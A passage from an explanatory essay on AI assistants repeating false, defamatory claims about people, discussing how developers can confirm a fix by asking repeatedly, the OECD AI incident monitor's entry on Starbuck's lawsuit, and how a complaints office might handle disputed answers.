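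The developer would have to ask the question many times before announcing a fix, because answers vary. Suppose a false claim still appears in 5% of answers and the answers are independent. A developer who asked 20 times would miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36), and would have to ask 59 times to bring that chance below 5%. The developer should also vary the wording, since Wolf River found different false claims under different searches.

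Outsiders already keep some records. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, and its entry on Starbuck's case is *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026). The entry's summary is AI-generated and labelled as such. A monitor like this can draw attention to an error, but only the developer can stop the assistant from repeating it.

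A complaints office with a named contact and a deadline would help people like Starbuck, but campaigners on contested subjects would use it too. If someone complains that an assistant misreported a paper, the developer can settle the matter by reading the paper. For complaints about selection, such as that the assistant should have named a different economist, giving in to whoever complains most would introduce a new slant. The developer could instead publish its decision and reasons, as Wikipedia's editors do when they rate a source.
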